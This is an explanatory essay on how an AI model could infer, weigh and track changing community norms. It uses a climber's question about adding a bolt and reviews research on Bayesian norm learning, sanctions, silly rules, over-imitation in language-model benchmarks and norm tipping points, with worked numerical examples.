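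The assistant can then go through the levels from the top. If the land manager forbids new bolts, it can stop and tell her so. If the manager allows them or has no rule, the assistant goes on to the area, the cliff and the route. It should record where it found permission and where it found nothing, because a local organisation's silence on retro-bolting isn't consent.

At each level, the assistant also has to identify who decides and look for signs that people follow those decisions. For this route, it could be the local organisation or the first ascensionist. She can write to both, and the assistant could offer to draft the letter. Waiting a few weeks for a reply is a small inconvenience to her compared with leaving a permanent hole in the cliff.

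The last check is for people the bolt affects who have no say among climbers. They may include Native nations, nearby residents or hikers on the path below. Climbing forums are a poor place to look for them. An agency's consultation records are better, although people who distrust the agency may not appear there.

Suppose the cliff is in a national forest, outside wilderness, and no current rule forbids the bolt. The local organisation has no policy, the first ascensionist says no, and the regulars are evenly split over whether that refusal is final. The assistant has done everything on the list and knows which people to listen to, but it still doesn't know whose answer counts when they disagree.

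An AI could break the tie by always following the strictest answer. This caution suits a permanent change to the rock, but it gives anyone who objects a veto, so the climbers who oppose new bolts would always win. Following the majority of regulars would favour the other side if the people who want bolts climb there more often. With either rule, the AI would be choosing between factions rather than finding out whose norms apply. In the meantime, the visitor can replace the rusted bolts in their old positions and leave the gap as it is.

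## Can an AI learn norms by watching what a community punishes?

The visitor's assistant may know which climbers to pay attention to but not what they expect. If nobody has written the rule down, the assistant could try to work it out from what the climbers do and how they react to each other. Researchers have tested this approach with simulated agents and, more recently, with language models.

### Inferring a norm from what people give up

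A climber who leaves a frightening stretch of rock without a bolt may be following a norm, or may just not want a bolt there. The simulated agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) try to separate these explanations. Each agent works out what the others would do if they cared only about their own interests. When many others keep passing up something that would benefit them, the agent infers that they share a norm against it.

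The model extends the Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act step by step. Their actions change the state of the world, and each agent receives a reward *R* that represents its own desires. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms, and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm *ν* is a yes-or-no test of an agent's behaviour so far, with *ν* = 1 for a violation and *ν* = 0 for compliance. Each agent has a degree of belief *P*(*ν*) that the norm exists and a cost *C*(*ν*) that it attaches to breaking it. It then tries to maximise

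*R* − Σ *P*(*ν*) × *C*(*ν*) × *ν*,

where the sum covers every possible norm. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of a norm and attaches a cost of 10 to breaking it treats a violation as a loss of 9.

Agents learn norms by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For a set of norms *N* and an observed action *a*,

new *P*(*N*) ∝ *P*(*a* given *N*) × old *P*(*N*).

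The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent finishes by rescaling its beliefs to add up to one. To find *P*(*a* given *N*), it calculates how valuable each available action would be to the other agent if the norms in *N* held. It assumes the other agent usually picks the more valuable actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that the other agent picks an action with value *Q* is proportional to *e* to the power *Q*.

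Suppose an agent walks past a ripe apple on its neighbour's land (the numbers are invented). If no norm forbids picking the apple, doing so is worth 2 points more than walking on, and the agent would walk on only about 12 per cent of the time. If a norm forbids it and breaking the norm carries a 3-point penalty, picking is worth 1 point less than walking on, and the agent would walk on about 73 per cent of the time. The agent is therefore about six times as likely to walk on if the norm exists. A learner that initially gave the norm a 5 per cent chance of existing would raise that to 24 per cent after seeing the agent walk on once, 66 per cent after seeing it twice and 92 per cent after seeing it three times.

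The learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and acts on them. This means it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the assumption may be false, since the others may be learning too.

### What the simulated agents learned

In the main experiment, agents gathered apples beside a river. Pollution in the river slowed the apples' regrowth, so somebody had to clean it. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that forbade taking apples from another agent's territory and one that required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent dirty. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps and judged which of 68 candidate norms they were following.

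By the end, the learner had accepted an average of 83 per cent of the real norms, meaning it was at least 95 per cent sure of each. Agents that learn norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its learner started with a list of possible rules and a model of how the world worked.

The learner also accepted many norms that nobody was following. It typically picked up about four real norms and around nine false ones, so only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, that share fell to 6 per cent.

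Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. A rule about a river that is more than 30 per cent dirty covers many of the same situations as one about a river that is more than 40 per cent dirty. The learner could not use its belief in one to rule out the other, because it updated each norm separately. Checking every combination of 68 norms would have required comparing about 300 billion billion sets.

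The learner inferred other false norms from coincidences in the environment. It concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, but the cleaners rarely let it get that dirty. Similarly, climbers don't bolt a cliff with plenty of cracks for removable gear, because they don't need to. An observer could mistake the absence of bolts for a prohibition.

The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps the learner was only about 40 per cent confident that the obligation existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that better learners would distinguish people who try to follow a norm and fail from people who have no such norm.

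They also tested whether norms would survive as novices replaced experienced agents. Prohibitions on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because everyone's behaviour gave evidence of them. The groups often forgot obligations that applied to one role, even with lifespans of 600 steps, since a novice might have only one other agent in that role to learn from. The first ascensionist's authority over a route could be similarly hard to learn, because a newcomer might rarely see anyone ask for permission.

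In another test, three learners began with no shared norms. Each sometimes followed rules that it was only partly confident existed, and the others took its behaviour as evidence for those rules. The group ended up sharing norms, many of which served no purpose. AI assistants that learn from one another's behaviour could similarly settle on a rule that no climber ever held.

None of these agents could punish anyone, so they learned only from seeing whether others complied. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built in a motivation to follow norms and left sanctions for later work. *Full-Stack Alignment* has since recommended norm-augmented Markov games as a promising way to build normatively competent agents, but it leaves open how to turn norms expressed in ordinary language into rules that such an agent can reason about. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had suggested using a language model to do this or to supply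 the learner's initial beliefs.

### What an observer can learn from a chopped bolt

Sanctions look like more direct evidence of norms, since people rarely punish behaviour they approve of. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), simulated agents could see every sanction in their group. Each agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished. Norms emerged in these groups.

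At a real cliff, the person who punishes may not represent the group. Suppose the visitor's assistant considers three explanations for why a cliff has so few bolts. The climbers may share a norm against bolts (N), there may be no norm because the routes rarely need bolts (P), or one faction may be enforcing its own view (F). The assistant starts by treating these explanations as equally likely, then learns three things in turn. The numbers are invented.

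| | N: shared norm | P: no norm | F: one faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| *Chance that a given route has no bolts* | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Belief after seeing 20 routes without bolts | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| *Chance that someone chops a new bolt within a month* | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Belief after someone chops it | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| *Chance that the bolt returns amid open argument* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
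| Belief after it returns | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0.81 |

For the first update, the assistant raises each chance to the twentieth power, which gives 0.67 for a shared norm, 0.12 for no norm and 0.29 for a faction. It then divides each result by their total, 1.08, to get its new beliefs.

The chopped bolt almost rules out the possibility that nobody minds. But chopping is equally likely under a shared norm or a faction, so a shared norm remains 2.3 times as likely as a faction. Then someone puts the bolt back and climbers argue about it openly, which is ten times as likely if only a faction objects than if the norm is shared. A faction is now the best explanation, about four times as likely as a shared norm.

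Suppose instead that the bolt had stayed out, and climbers who had no part in removing it had criticised the person who placed it. If the chance of this outcome is 0.6 when the norm is shared, 0.15 when only a faction holds it and 0.05 when there is no norm, the assistant's belief in a shared norm rises from 0.69 to 0.90. A sanction is therefore good evidence that somebody objects, but the assistant needs to see how other members respond before it concludes that the community as a whole objects.

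The assistant also has to include a faction among its possible explanations. If it compared only a shared norm with no norm, it would be 99 per cent sure of a shared norm after the chopping. The argument that followed wouldn't change its mind, because neither explanation predicts an argument. The agents that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built have this weakness, since they assume that any norm they find is shared by everybody.

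The result depends heavily on the assistant's guesses. People do argue about norms they share, as on Pikes Peak, where both sides accepted roughly the same rule but disagreed about how it applied. If the chance of open argument under a shared norm were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the assistant would end up assigning a probability of about 0.48 to a shared norm and 0.52 to a faction.

The twenty routes may also be weaker evidence than they look. If one person made all the first ascents, the routes may reflect that person's taste and should count as little more than one observation. One observation would leave the three explanations at 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33, almost where they started. The calculation also assumes that the norm doesn't change while the assistant learns it, and that the assistant hears about a representative sample of bolts and arguments, which written sources may not provide.

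People make similar allowances when they see someone punished. In the experiments in *What people learn from punishment*, observers judged an act after an authority had decided how to punish it. Whether they took the punishment as a sign that the act was wrong depended on whether they thought the authority cared about justice. They also inferred the authority's motives from whether the punishment was proportionate to the act. A climber who already thinks a bolt is harmless may therefore learn more about the motives of the person who chopped it than about whether placing it was wrong.

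### Why pointless rules can help a learner

An AI might also try to recognise norms by their usefulness, on the theory that a real rule must protect something. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, to show why this can fail. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, use only dark feathers, and carry many more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly better would leave out much of this work.

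Among the Awá, one man makes unusually long arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and the ethnographers describe him as the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this reaction better evidence of a rule than the uselessness of a practice. A group can have a useless habit without minding when somebody drops it.

"Legible Normativity for AI Alignment: The Value of Silly Rules" calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, although it may mean a great deal to the people who hold it. The paper argues that such rules help members find out whether the group still enforces its norms. Important rules give members fewer chances to find out, and a member who relies on enforcement that no longer exists may get hurt. When someone breaks a silly rule, members can see how others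 respond while little is at stake.

In the model, members meet in pairs, and belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members will punish violations that harm somebody else. Each member keeps a running count of people who would punish and people who wouldn't. A member who has recently lost confidence in the group starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8. This member estimates that 60 per cent would punish, but the estimate is based on the equivalent of only two observations. If the next person wouldn't punish, the estimate falls to 1.2 out of 3, or 40 per cent, and the group no longer looks worthwhile.

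If nine in every ten interactions involve a silly rule, the member observes ten people in the time it would otherwise take to observe one. If six of those ten would punish, the estimate is still 60 per cent (7.2 out of 12), and the member has good reason to stay.

The simulations used groups of 100 in which 60 per cent of members would actually punish violations. When groups had many silly rules that were easy to enforce, about 75 per cent of them survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40 per cent would punish, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for members who were losing out by staying. But when members were already confident about the group, they learned little from silly rules, which only added burdens.

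Silly rules can also help agents learn how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to gather 24 kinds of berry, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, so agents had great difficulty working out which kind was poisonous. In some groups, an agent that ate the poisonous kind appeared a different colour to the others, who earned points for punishing it. Other groups also had a silly rule, under which agents changed colour after eating one particular harmless kind.

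The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo, and they learned to avoid it better with both the useful taboo and a pointless one than with the useful taboo alone. The pointless taboo gave them more practice at punishing, and they were less likely to relapse into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. It also raised the groups' total earnings, but only in the middle stages of learning, because punishing agents for eating a harmless berry is a waste. The simulation marked offenders, so the agents did not have to infer the rules. The experiment is evidence that silly rules help agents learn to enforce and obey norms, but not that they help an outsider discover what the norms are.

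An outsider could still benefit from minor rules. Suppose the regulars at a climbing cliff dislike people leaving ropes on a particular boulder. If a visitor leaves her rope there, someone may correct her within minutes, and she can see whether the other regulars agree, without drilling a hole in the rock. But what she learns about the boulder may not apply to bolts. The model in *Legible Normativity* assumes that the same people punish every kind of violation, whereas real climbers may agree about the boulder but not about bolts.

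Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating silly and important rules alike. Dress codes can vary between places for no reason, while rules against dangerous driving usually vary only for a reason. An AI that missed this difference would make poor predictions about an unfamiliar community, and when it couldn't follow every rule, it would be as willing to break an important one as a silly one.

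If people learn about one another partly by seeing who enforces silly rules, a large number of AI agents that join human groups and ignore those rules could make the whole system harder for people to understand.

### A newcomer that must find the rule

In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested whether language models can learn silly rules from a community's behaviour. They wrote 48 norms that were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Some required a symbol, a particular phrase or a certain number of paragraphs. Others used invented words, such as a rule that every message must begin with "gramblix" and another that members must write "drendal" instead of "and".

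Two AI agents running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano knew the norm and followed it while they discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, did not know the norm. When its message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response." When it complied, they shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. The newcomer mostly watched at first but took part more often over 50 questions.

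Wynn and colleagues compared a newcomer that had only a memory of past debates with newcomers that had one of four "normative modules". Each module edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it, using a language model that can be more powerful than the newcomer's own.

| Method | Evidence it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | The last ten debates | Leaves the newcomer to write its own message |
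| Direct Edit | Debates between members | Edits the draft to resemble the members' messages |
| Infer + Edit | Debates between members | Writes down the rule, then edits the draft to follow it |
| Contrastive | Members' debates and the newcomer's failed attempts | Looks for the difference, writes down the rule, then edits |
| Theory of Mind | Both sides' messages and its own earlier guesses | Estimates what each member believes the rule is, then writes it down and edits |

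With memory alone, the newcomer's accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. The newcomer also largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic.

The modules helped, but unevenly. Those running on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm in 68.5 per cent of rounds on average, compared with 35.8 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 34.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the most successful module, at 61.4 per cent, although it never produces an explicit rule. Infer + Edit depended most on the model it ran on, with 63.3 per cent on Gemma 4 31B but only 11.9 per cent on GPT-5 Nano and 5.9 per cent on Qwen3 8B.

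Some norms were much harder than others. The newcomers included a required check mark 79.0 per cent of the time, but used the word "true" exactly twice only 5.9 per cent of the time. A separate table in the paper gives lower averages, 54.5 and 4.6 per cent, but the gap is still large. On the harder norms, a model may sometimes have identified the rule but broken it by miscounting. To separate these two problems, NormGym also tested models that already knew the rule.

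Other differences are harder to explain. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6 per cent of the time when that was the required word. Both norms have the same form and both words are meaningless, so a model that had learned to identify norms in general should follow the two at more similar rates.

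More elaborate reasoning about other agents barely helped. In a smaller test with six norms, Qwen3 8B followed the norm 20.0 per cent of the time with the Theory of Mind module, and 21.1 per cent when estimates of what the members thought about the newcomer were added. Both figures come from a single run per norm, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Copying too much

Members of real communities also have personal habits, so Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks that the group did not enforce, such as always using a particular word. They then measured over-imitation, meaning that a newcomer copied any of these quirks, whether or not it also followed the norm.

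The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which use evidence of sanctions, copied quirks somewhat less than Infer + Edit but still did not reliably separate the norm from the quirks.

A guest at a formal dinner who doesn't know which table manners matter may sensibly copy all of them, and an extra star in a message does almost no harm. But the rules that the modules wrote suggest that their copying was not just a precaution. In one community, the only real norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another community, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module's rule left out the star and required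 "velmish" instead.

Wynn and colleagues then made copying harder. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members quirks that took up a lot of space, such as opening with a fourteen-line Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that could tell which behaviour mattered would have skipped the sonnet and kept the norm.

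Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half. The fall was largest for the newcomers that had copied the most before, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that these newcomers kept copying despite the burden. That inference is reasonable but indirect. The test also changed more than the burden of copying, because a sonnet is much more noticeable than a star.

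They contrast this with research on children, though they tested no children themselves. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describes the classic experiment, in which three- and four-year-olds watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box and copied even the steps that plainly did nothing. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps. Children may copy these steps partly because they take them for norms. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a downside. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes how children adjust what they copy based on what they think the other person is trying to do and whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention.

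People aren't always so selective. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment copied useless actions at high rates. The study discusses the theory that people copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary parts as they gain experience. If that is right, it is fairer to criticize the models for failing to drop the quirks later, when they had up to 50 questions to do so.

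Some of the failures may come from how Wynn and colleagues built the modules. The Theory of Mind module received members' messages without clear author labels, which makes it harder to tell one member's habit from a shared practice. The researchers also instructed it to ignore message length, although some of the norms were about length. The Contrastive module's editing instructions specified plain text with no special characters, although many norms required a symbol or an emoji. The modules' underlying models were all fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

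The community was also much simpler than most real ones. A single newcomer joined two members who followed one fixed norm and always refused to help when the newcomer broke it. They never gave a reason, whereas human members often explain what someone did wrong, as Shambaugh did for MJ Rathbun.

Most importantly, the members never disagreed about the norm, and neither tried to enforce a quirk as if it were a rule. The models had trouble separating a norm from habits that nobody enforced. A faction's rule would be harder to separate from a norm, because some members do enforce it. An assistant that learned in the same way from the bolt-cutting on Pikes Peak could easily have mistaken two men's rule for one that everyone shared.

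Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should work out whether the group would still have punished a message without a particular feature. In their debates, a newcomer could leave out the star and see whether the others still replied. The visitor can't experiment like this with a bolt, but her assistant can suggest that, before drilling, she describe it to several regulars, including some who don't usually climb together, and ask each of them who else would object.

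## How can an AI notice that a norm has changed?

The regulars at the visitor's cliff may all agree on a rule about extra bolts, then all agree on a different one a few years later. An assistant that had correctly learned the old rule would then give the next visitor a wrong answer. American climbers have deliberately changed their rules more than once, and at least once very quickly.

### Why climbers change their rules

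In *Modern American rock climbing*, Hamilton (1979) argued that these changes occur because climbers gain recognition by creating new climbs but have a finite amount of rock to create them on. Hamilton expressed this theory as a simple differential equation, which describes how fast something changes, and found it generally consistent with data over time from several American climbing areas.

The equation below is not Hamilton's, but it combines the same two features. *N* is the number of routes at a cliff, *K* is the number that the current rules make possible, and *r* measures climbers' appetite for new ones:

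d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Suppose *r* is 0.2 and *K* is 400. Climbers add 20 routes a year when the cliff has 200, but only about 4 a year when it has 380. If they accept bolts on faces without cracks for removable gear, *K* might rise to 1,000, and they would add about 47 routes a year. Ambitious climbers therefore have the most to gain from a new rule when they are running out of rock under the old one. An assistant could expect rules to be less stable at such cliffs, though the match with past data is only modest evidence that scarcity caused the changes.

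Climbers can also change what counts as a first, in Hamilton's sense. Until about 1970, North American climbers protected themselves mainly with pitons, steel spikes that they hammered into cracks. The hard steel pitons of the 1960s were easy to remove, so each party hammered them in and out of the same cracks, which scarred the rock. In 1971 John Stannard, a leading climber, stopped carrying pitons and used only nuts, metal wedges that climbers slot into cracks by hand. He put a logbook in a climbing shop in New Paltz, New York, where anyone could claim credit for the first ascent of an existing route using nuts alone.

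Most free climbers on the East Coast switched from pitons to nuts within a year, and climbers across North America stopped relying mainly on pitons in less than three years. Sports Illustrated's *Stone Walls, Stout Hearts* (1978) reported that pitons had been standard equipment ten years earlier but that many climbers now "spurned and scorned" them. Nuts were also quicker to place, so climbers had reasons of both convenience and principle to switch. No comparable advantage makes it easy for climbers to give up bolts or to accept them.

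A few prominent people led the change. Carter and colleagues cite Hamilton's point that a fairly narrow elite has often set climbing's rules. An assistant that watched only typical climbers would have noticed the change late.

### How large a minority can overturn a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on one name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

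In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, most of the other players switched. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched.

The researchers' model explains why a quarter can be enough. Each player remembers about twelve recent partners and picks the name that would have matched most of them. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of the last twelve used it is about 0.07 per cent. If 25 per cent use it, the chance is about 1.4 per cent, some twenty times higher. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

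Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent isn't a universal figure. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent, and *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites evidence that some changes in English and Spanish usage needed a minority as small as 0.3 per cent. The players in Centola's experiment also had no reason to care which name won, whereas climbers care a great deal about bolts. When the researchers biased simulated players towards the old name, a slightly larger minority still overturned it, but they did not test this with people.

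An observer may see little sign that a norm is about to change. In simulations of 1,000 people, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* found that a new behaviour took off within 150 steps if more than 25 per cent of people were committed to it, but didn't take off in 50,000 steps if fewer than 19 per cent were. Between those figures, the time it took depended heavily on how many of the uncommitted people were "explorers". So an assistant can't treat a long period without visible change as proof that a norm will last.

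People may also keep following a norm after they privately stop supporting it. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) set up small societies in which people's preferences gradually shifted away from the established behaviour. In 96 per cent of these societies, their model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. In the model, people weigh the benefit of deviating against the penalty for acting differently from others. When participants chose the penalty themselves, they made it too high, and harmful norms survived. The model was this accurate partly because the experimenters knew everyone's preferences, which an assistant at a cliff would not.

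Groups of AI agents can behave very differently from groups of people. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) ran a similar test with language models. A committed group of 2 per cent was enough to overturn a convention in one population of Llama 3 agents, but a population of Llama 2 agents needed 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned a convention with no committed group, because the model was strongly biased towards the alternative. If climbers' assistants settled questions among themselves, the outcome could depend more on which model they ran than on what the climbers wanted.

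### Updating a belief that can expire

The earlier calculation about a chopped bolt assumed that the norm stays the same while the assistant learns it. To drop that assumption, the assistant needs one extra step before each update. If *b* is its belief that the norm is in force and *h* is the chance that the norm flips between observations, then

new *b* = *b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)*h*.

The first term covers a norm that was in force and still is, and the second covers one that had lapsed and has come back. The assistant then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation as before.

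Suppose the assistant is 99.99 per cent sure that a cliff has a norm against adding bolts (all numbers here are invented). When somebody adds a bolt, the chance that nobody objects is 0.1 if the norm holds and 0.6 if it has lapsed, since a few longtime climbers might still object. The assistant then sees bolt after bolt added without objection.

| Unopposed bolts seen | Belief in the norm if *h* = 0 | Belief in the norm if *h* = 0.05 |
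|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.9994 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

With *h* at zero, the assistant starts with odds of 9,999 to 1 that the norm still holds and divides them by six for each bolt, so it needs six bolts before it thinks the norm has probably lapsed. With *h* at 0.05, it needs two. Most of the difference arises before the first bolt, when the extra step lowers its belief to 0.95.

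The faster learner also makes more mistakes. Suppose the norm is still fully in force and climbers object to nine violations in ten. Some unopposed violations will fall close together by chance, and the learner with *h* = 0.05 will wrongly conclude two or three times in every hundred violations that the norm has probably lapsed. After two unopposed bolts in a row, climbers must object to the next two before the learner concludes that the norm probably still holds. The error may be harmless if nobody asks in the meantime, but a visitor who does ask could drill because of it.

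The assistant makes a more serious error when it misjudges how strictly people enforce the norm. Suppose the regulars who would object climb only at weekends, and someone adds bolts on several Tuesdays. Nobody objects, because those regulars aren't there. The lack of a reaction is then about equally likely whether or not the norm holds, so it should barely affect the assistant's belief. If the assistant still uses 0.1 and 0.6 for these two probabilities, two Tuesdays without objections will convince it that the climbers have dropped the norm.

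Enforcement can also stop for reasons unrelated to the rule. When the board of the Pikes Peak Climbers Alliance declared that it did not condone removing bolts, it gave members a reason to stop removing them, whatever they thought of the bolts. The assistant therefore needs to check who saw the violation, whether they could have reacted safely, and whether they reacted in a way it could detect, since cold silence in a car park, for example, leaves no record.

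*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses another method to catch harmful norms that emerge among AI agents. Its monitor keeps a running total of how far some measurement, such as inequality between agents, has drifted above its usual level. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, then resets to zero. A monitor for bolts could add 0.7 for each unopposed violation and subtract 0.3 for each opposed one, never going below zero. With a threshold of 2, three unopposed bolts in a row would trigger an alarm. The designer has to choose the threshold instead of guessing *h*, which involves the same compromise between speed and false alarms. The method also limits the total rate of alarms across all the norms it monitors, which an assistant covering hundreds of cliffs would also need to do.

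### Old text

Much of what an assistant knows about a cliff comes from text that someone wrote years ago. The same formula gives a rough way to discount it. If the assistant learns nothing new for *n* years, its belief moves towards one half:

*b* after *n* years = 0.5 + (*b* − 0.5)(1 − 2*h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 0.05 a year and a guidebook was certainly right about a norm when it came out, the probability that it is still right is about 0.67 after ten years and 0.56 after twenty. The formula assumes that a lapsed norm is as likely to return as a current one is to lapse, which is often wrong. It also assumes the same chance of change every year, but the piton change and the tipping experiments suggest that norms stay stable for long periods and then shift suddenly. An assistant could raise *h* when it sees a reason for change, such as new equipment, a threat to close the cliff or an influx of new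 climbers.

A language model doesn't discount old text in this way unless its developers or instructions make it. A norm that lasted thirty years leaves behind many guidebooks and forum threads, while the norm that replaced it last spring may appear in only a few posts. If 300 old posts oppose extra bolts and 20 recent ones accept them, a model that counted each post equally would give the old rule about 94 per cent of the weight. A model trained on American climbing books published up to 1969 would recommend pitons.

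Wynn and colleagues argue that norms change too quickly, and differ too much between communities, for a model to keep up through training alone. A developer can retrain the model or give it a search tool, but searching helps only if someone has written about the change and the model checks the date of what it finds.

A model could instead watch the community, but current models neglect much of the evidence that a norm has lapsed. In NormGym, the benchmark with hidden rules, Li and colleagues found that the stronger models improved their guesses quickly over the first 50 of 200 steps and then mostly stopped, although they were still being penalised for breaking the rule. Models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others act without penalty. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six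 squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this belief while others made 173 such moves without penalty, and dropped it only when it received a penalty of its own.

Those 173 moves are the same kind of evidence as an unopposed bolt. A model that ignores such evidence would tend to keep treating a norm as in force after everyone else had dropped it. It would detect the change only by breaking the norm, which it would have little reason to do. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on related tasks, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

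Neither NormGym nor the experiment by Wynn and colleagues changes a rule partway through, so neither measures how quickly a model notices a change. *SCENE* (2026) tests models in simulated group chats, and researchers could adapt one of its measures. That measure counts how many times other members demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it, then calculates the share of the model's later actions that also broke it. A model that learns from the demonstrations should break the norm less often after seeing more of them. If the other members switched to a new norm halfway through, the same measure could show whether the model switched too.

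### When someone announces the change

Sometimes a person states that a norm has changed, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns people's privacy rules from ordinary sentences and checks them before it shares anything. For each statement, SocialBot stores the situation in which it applies, the behaviour it covers, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. When SocialBot decides whether it may act, it treats obligatory and optional behaviour as permitted.

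A changed norm is hard to notice because people rarely withdraw their earlier statements and instead add new ones that conflict with them. SocialBot assumes that sharing is forbidden unless the person has permitted it, then applies rules to decide which statement prevails. The examples below follow a user called Karli.

| Karli's statements | Does order matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A broad ban on sharing her medical records, then permission to tell her husband her prescriptions | Yes | SocialBot may tell her husband her prescriptions and nothing else |
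| An instruction to share her health conditions with her children, then a broad ban | Yes | The ban cancels the instruction |
| Permission to share her medical records, and a ban on telling her husband her prescriptions | No | SocialBot may share the records, but may not tell her husband her prescriptions |
| Permission to share her medical records, and a ban on upsetting her husband | No | SocialBot may share them unless doing so upsets him |

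Olson and colleagues proved that these results follow from their rules, and that the rules never classify the same act as both permitted and forbidden. They then tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering every combination of conflict in their design, and it responded correctly in all of them. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then allows sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. The test shows that SocialBot applies its rules reliably to the kind of sentences it was built to understand, which is much easier than following a real conversation.

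The rules also favour old bans. If Karli first forbids SocialBot to tell her husband about her prescriptions and later says her medical records may be shared with anyone, SocialBot still won't tell him, because a broad permission doesn't remove a narrower ban. This precaution is sensible for medical secrets but a drawback for tracking norms, because communities often relax rules in general terms, and the assistant would keep enforcing every specific ban the community didn't mention.

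SocialBot could still help with the part of the bolt question that one person decides. A first ascensionist might write in 2015 that nobody should touch her routes, and in 2026 that climbers may replace the bolts on one of them. SocialBot could work out that replacement is now fine on that route and that nothing else has changed. But Olson and colleagues acknowledge that it follows one person's stated wishes and can't weigh several people's against each other. Communities also often change their minds without anyone announcing it.

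### Which signals come first

Private opinion often changes before anything visible does. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes how a norm can collapse quickly when many people already dislike it but fear the consequences of saying so. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* notes that observers therefore find it hard to tell whether a norm reflects current attitudes or lags behind them. A survey could look for this by asking climbers both what they think of extra bolts and what they expect other climbers to think. If most accept the bolts but believe others don't, the norm could change soon after somebody publishes the results.

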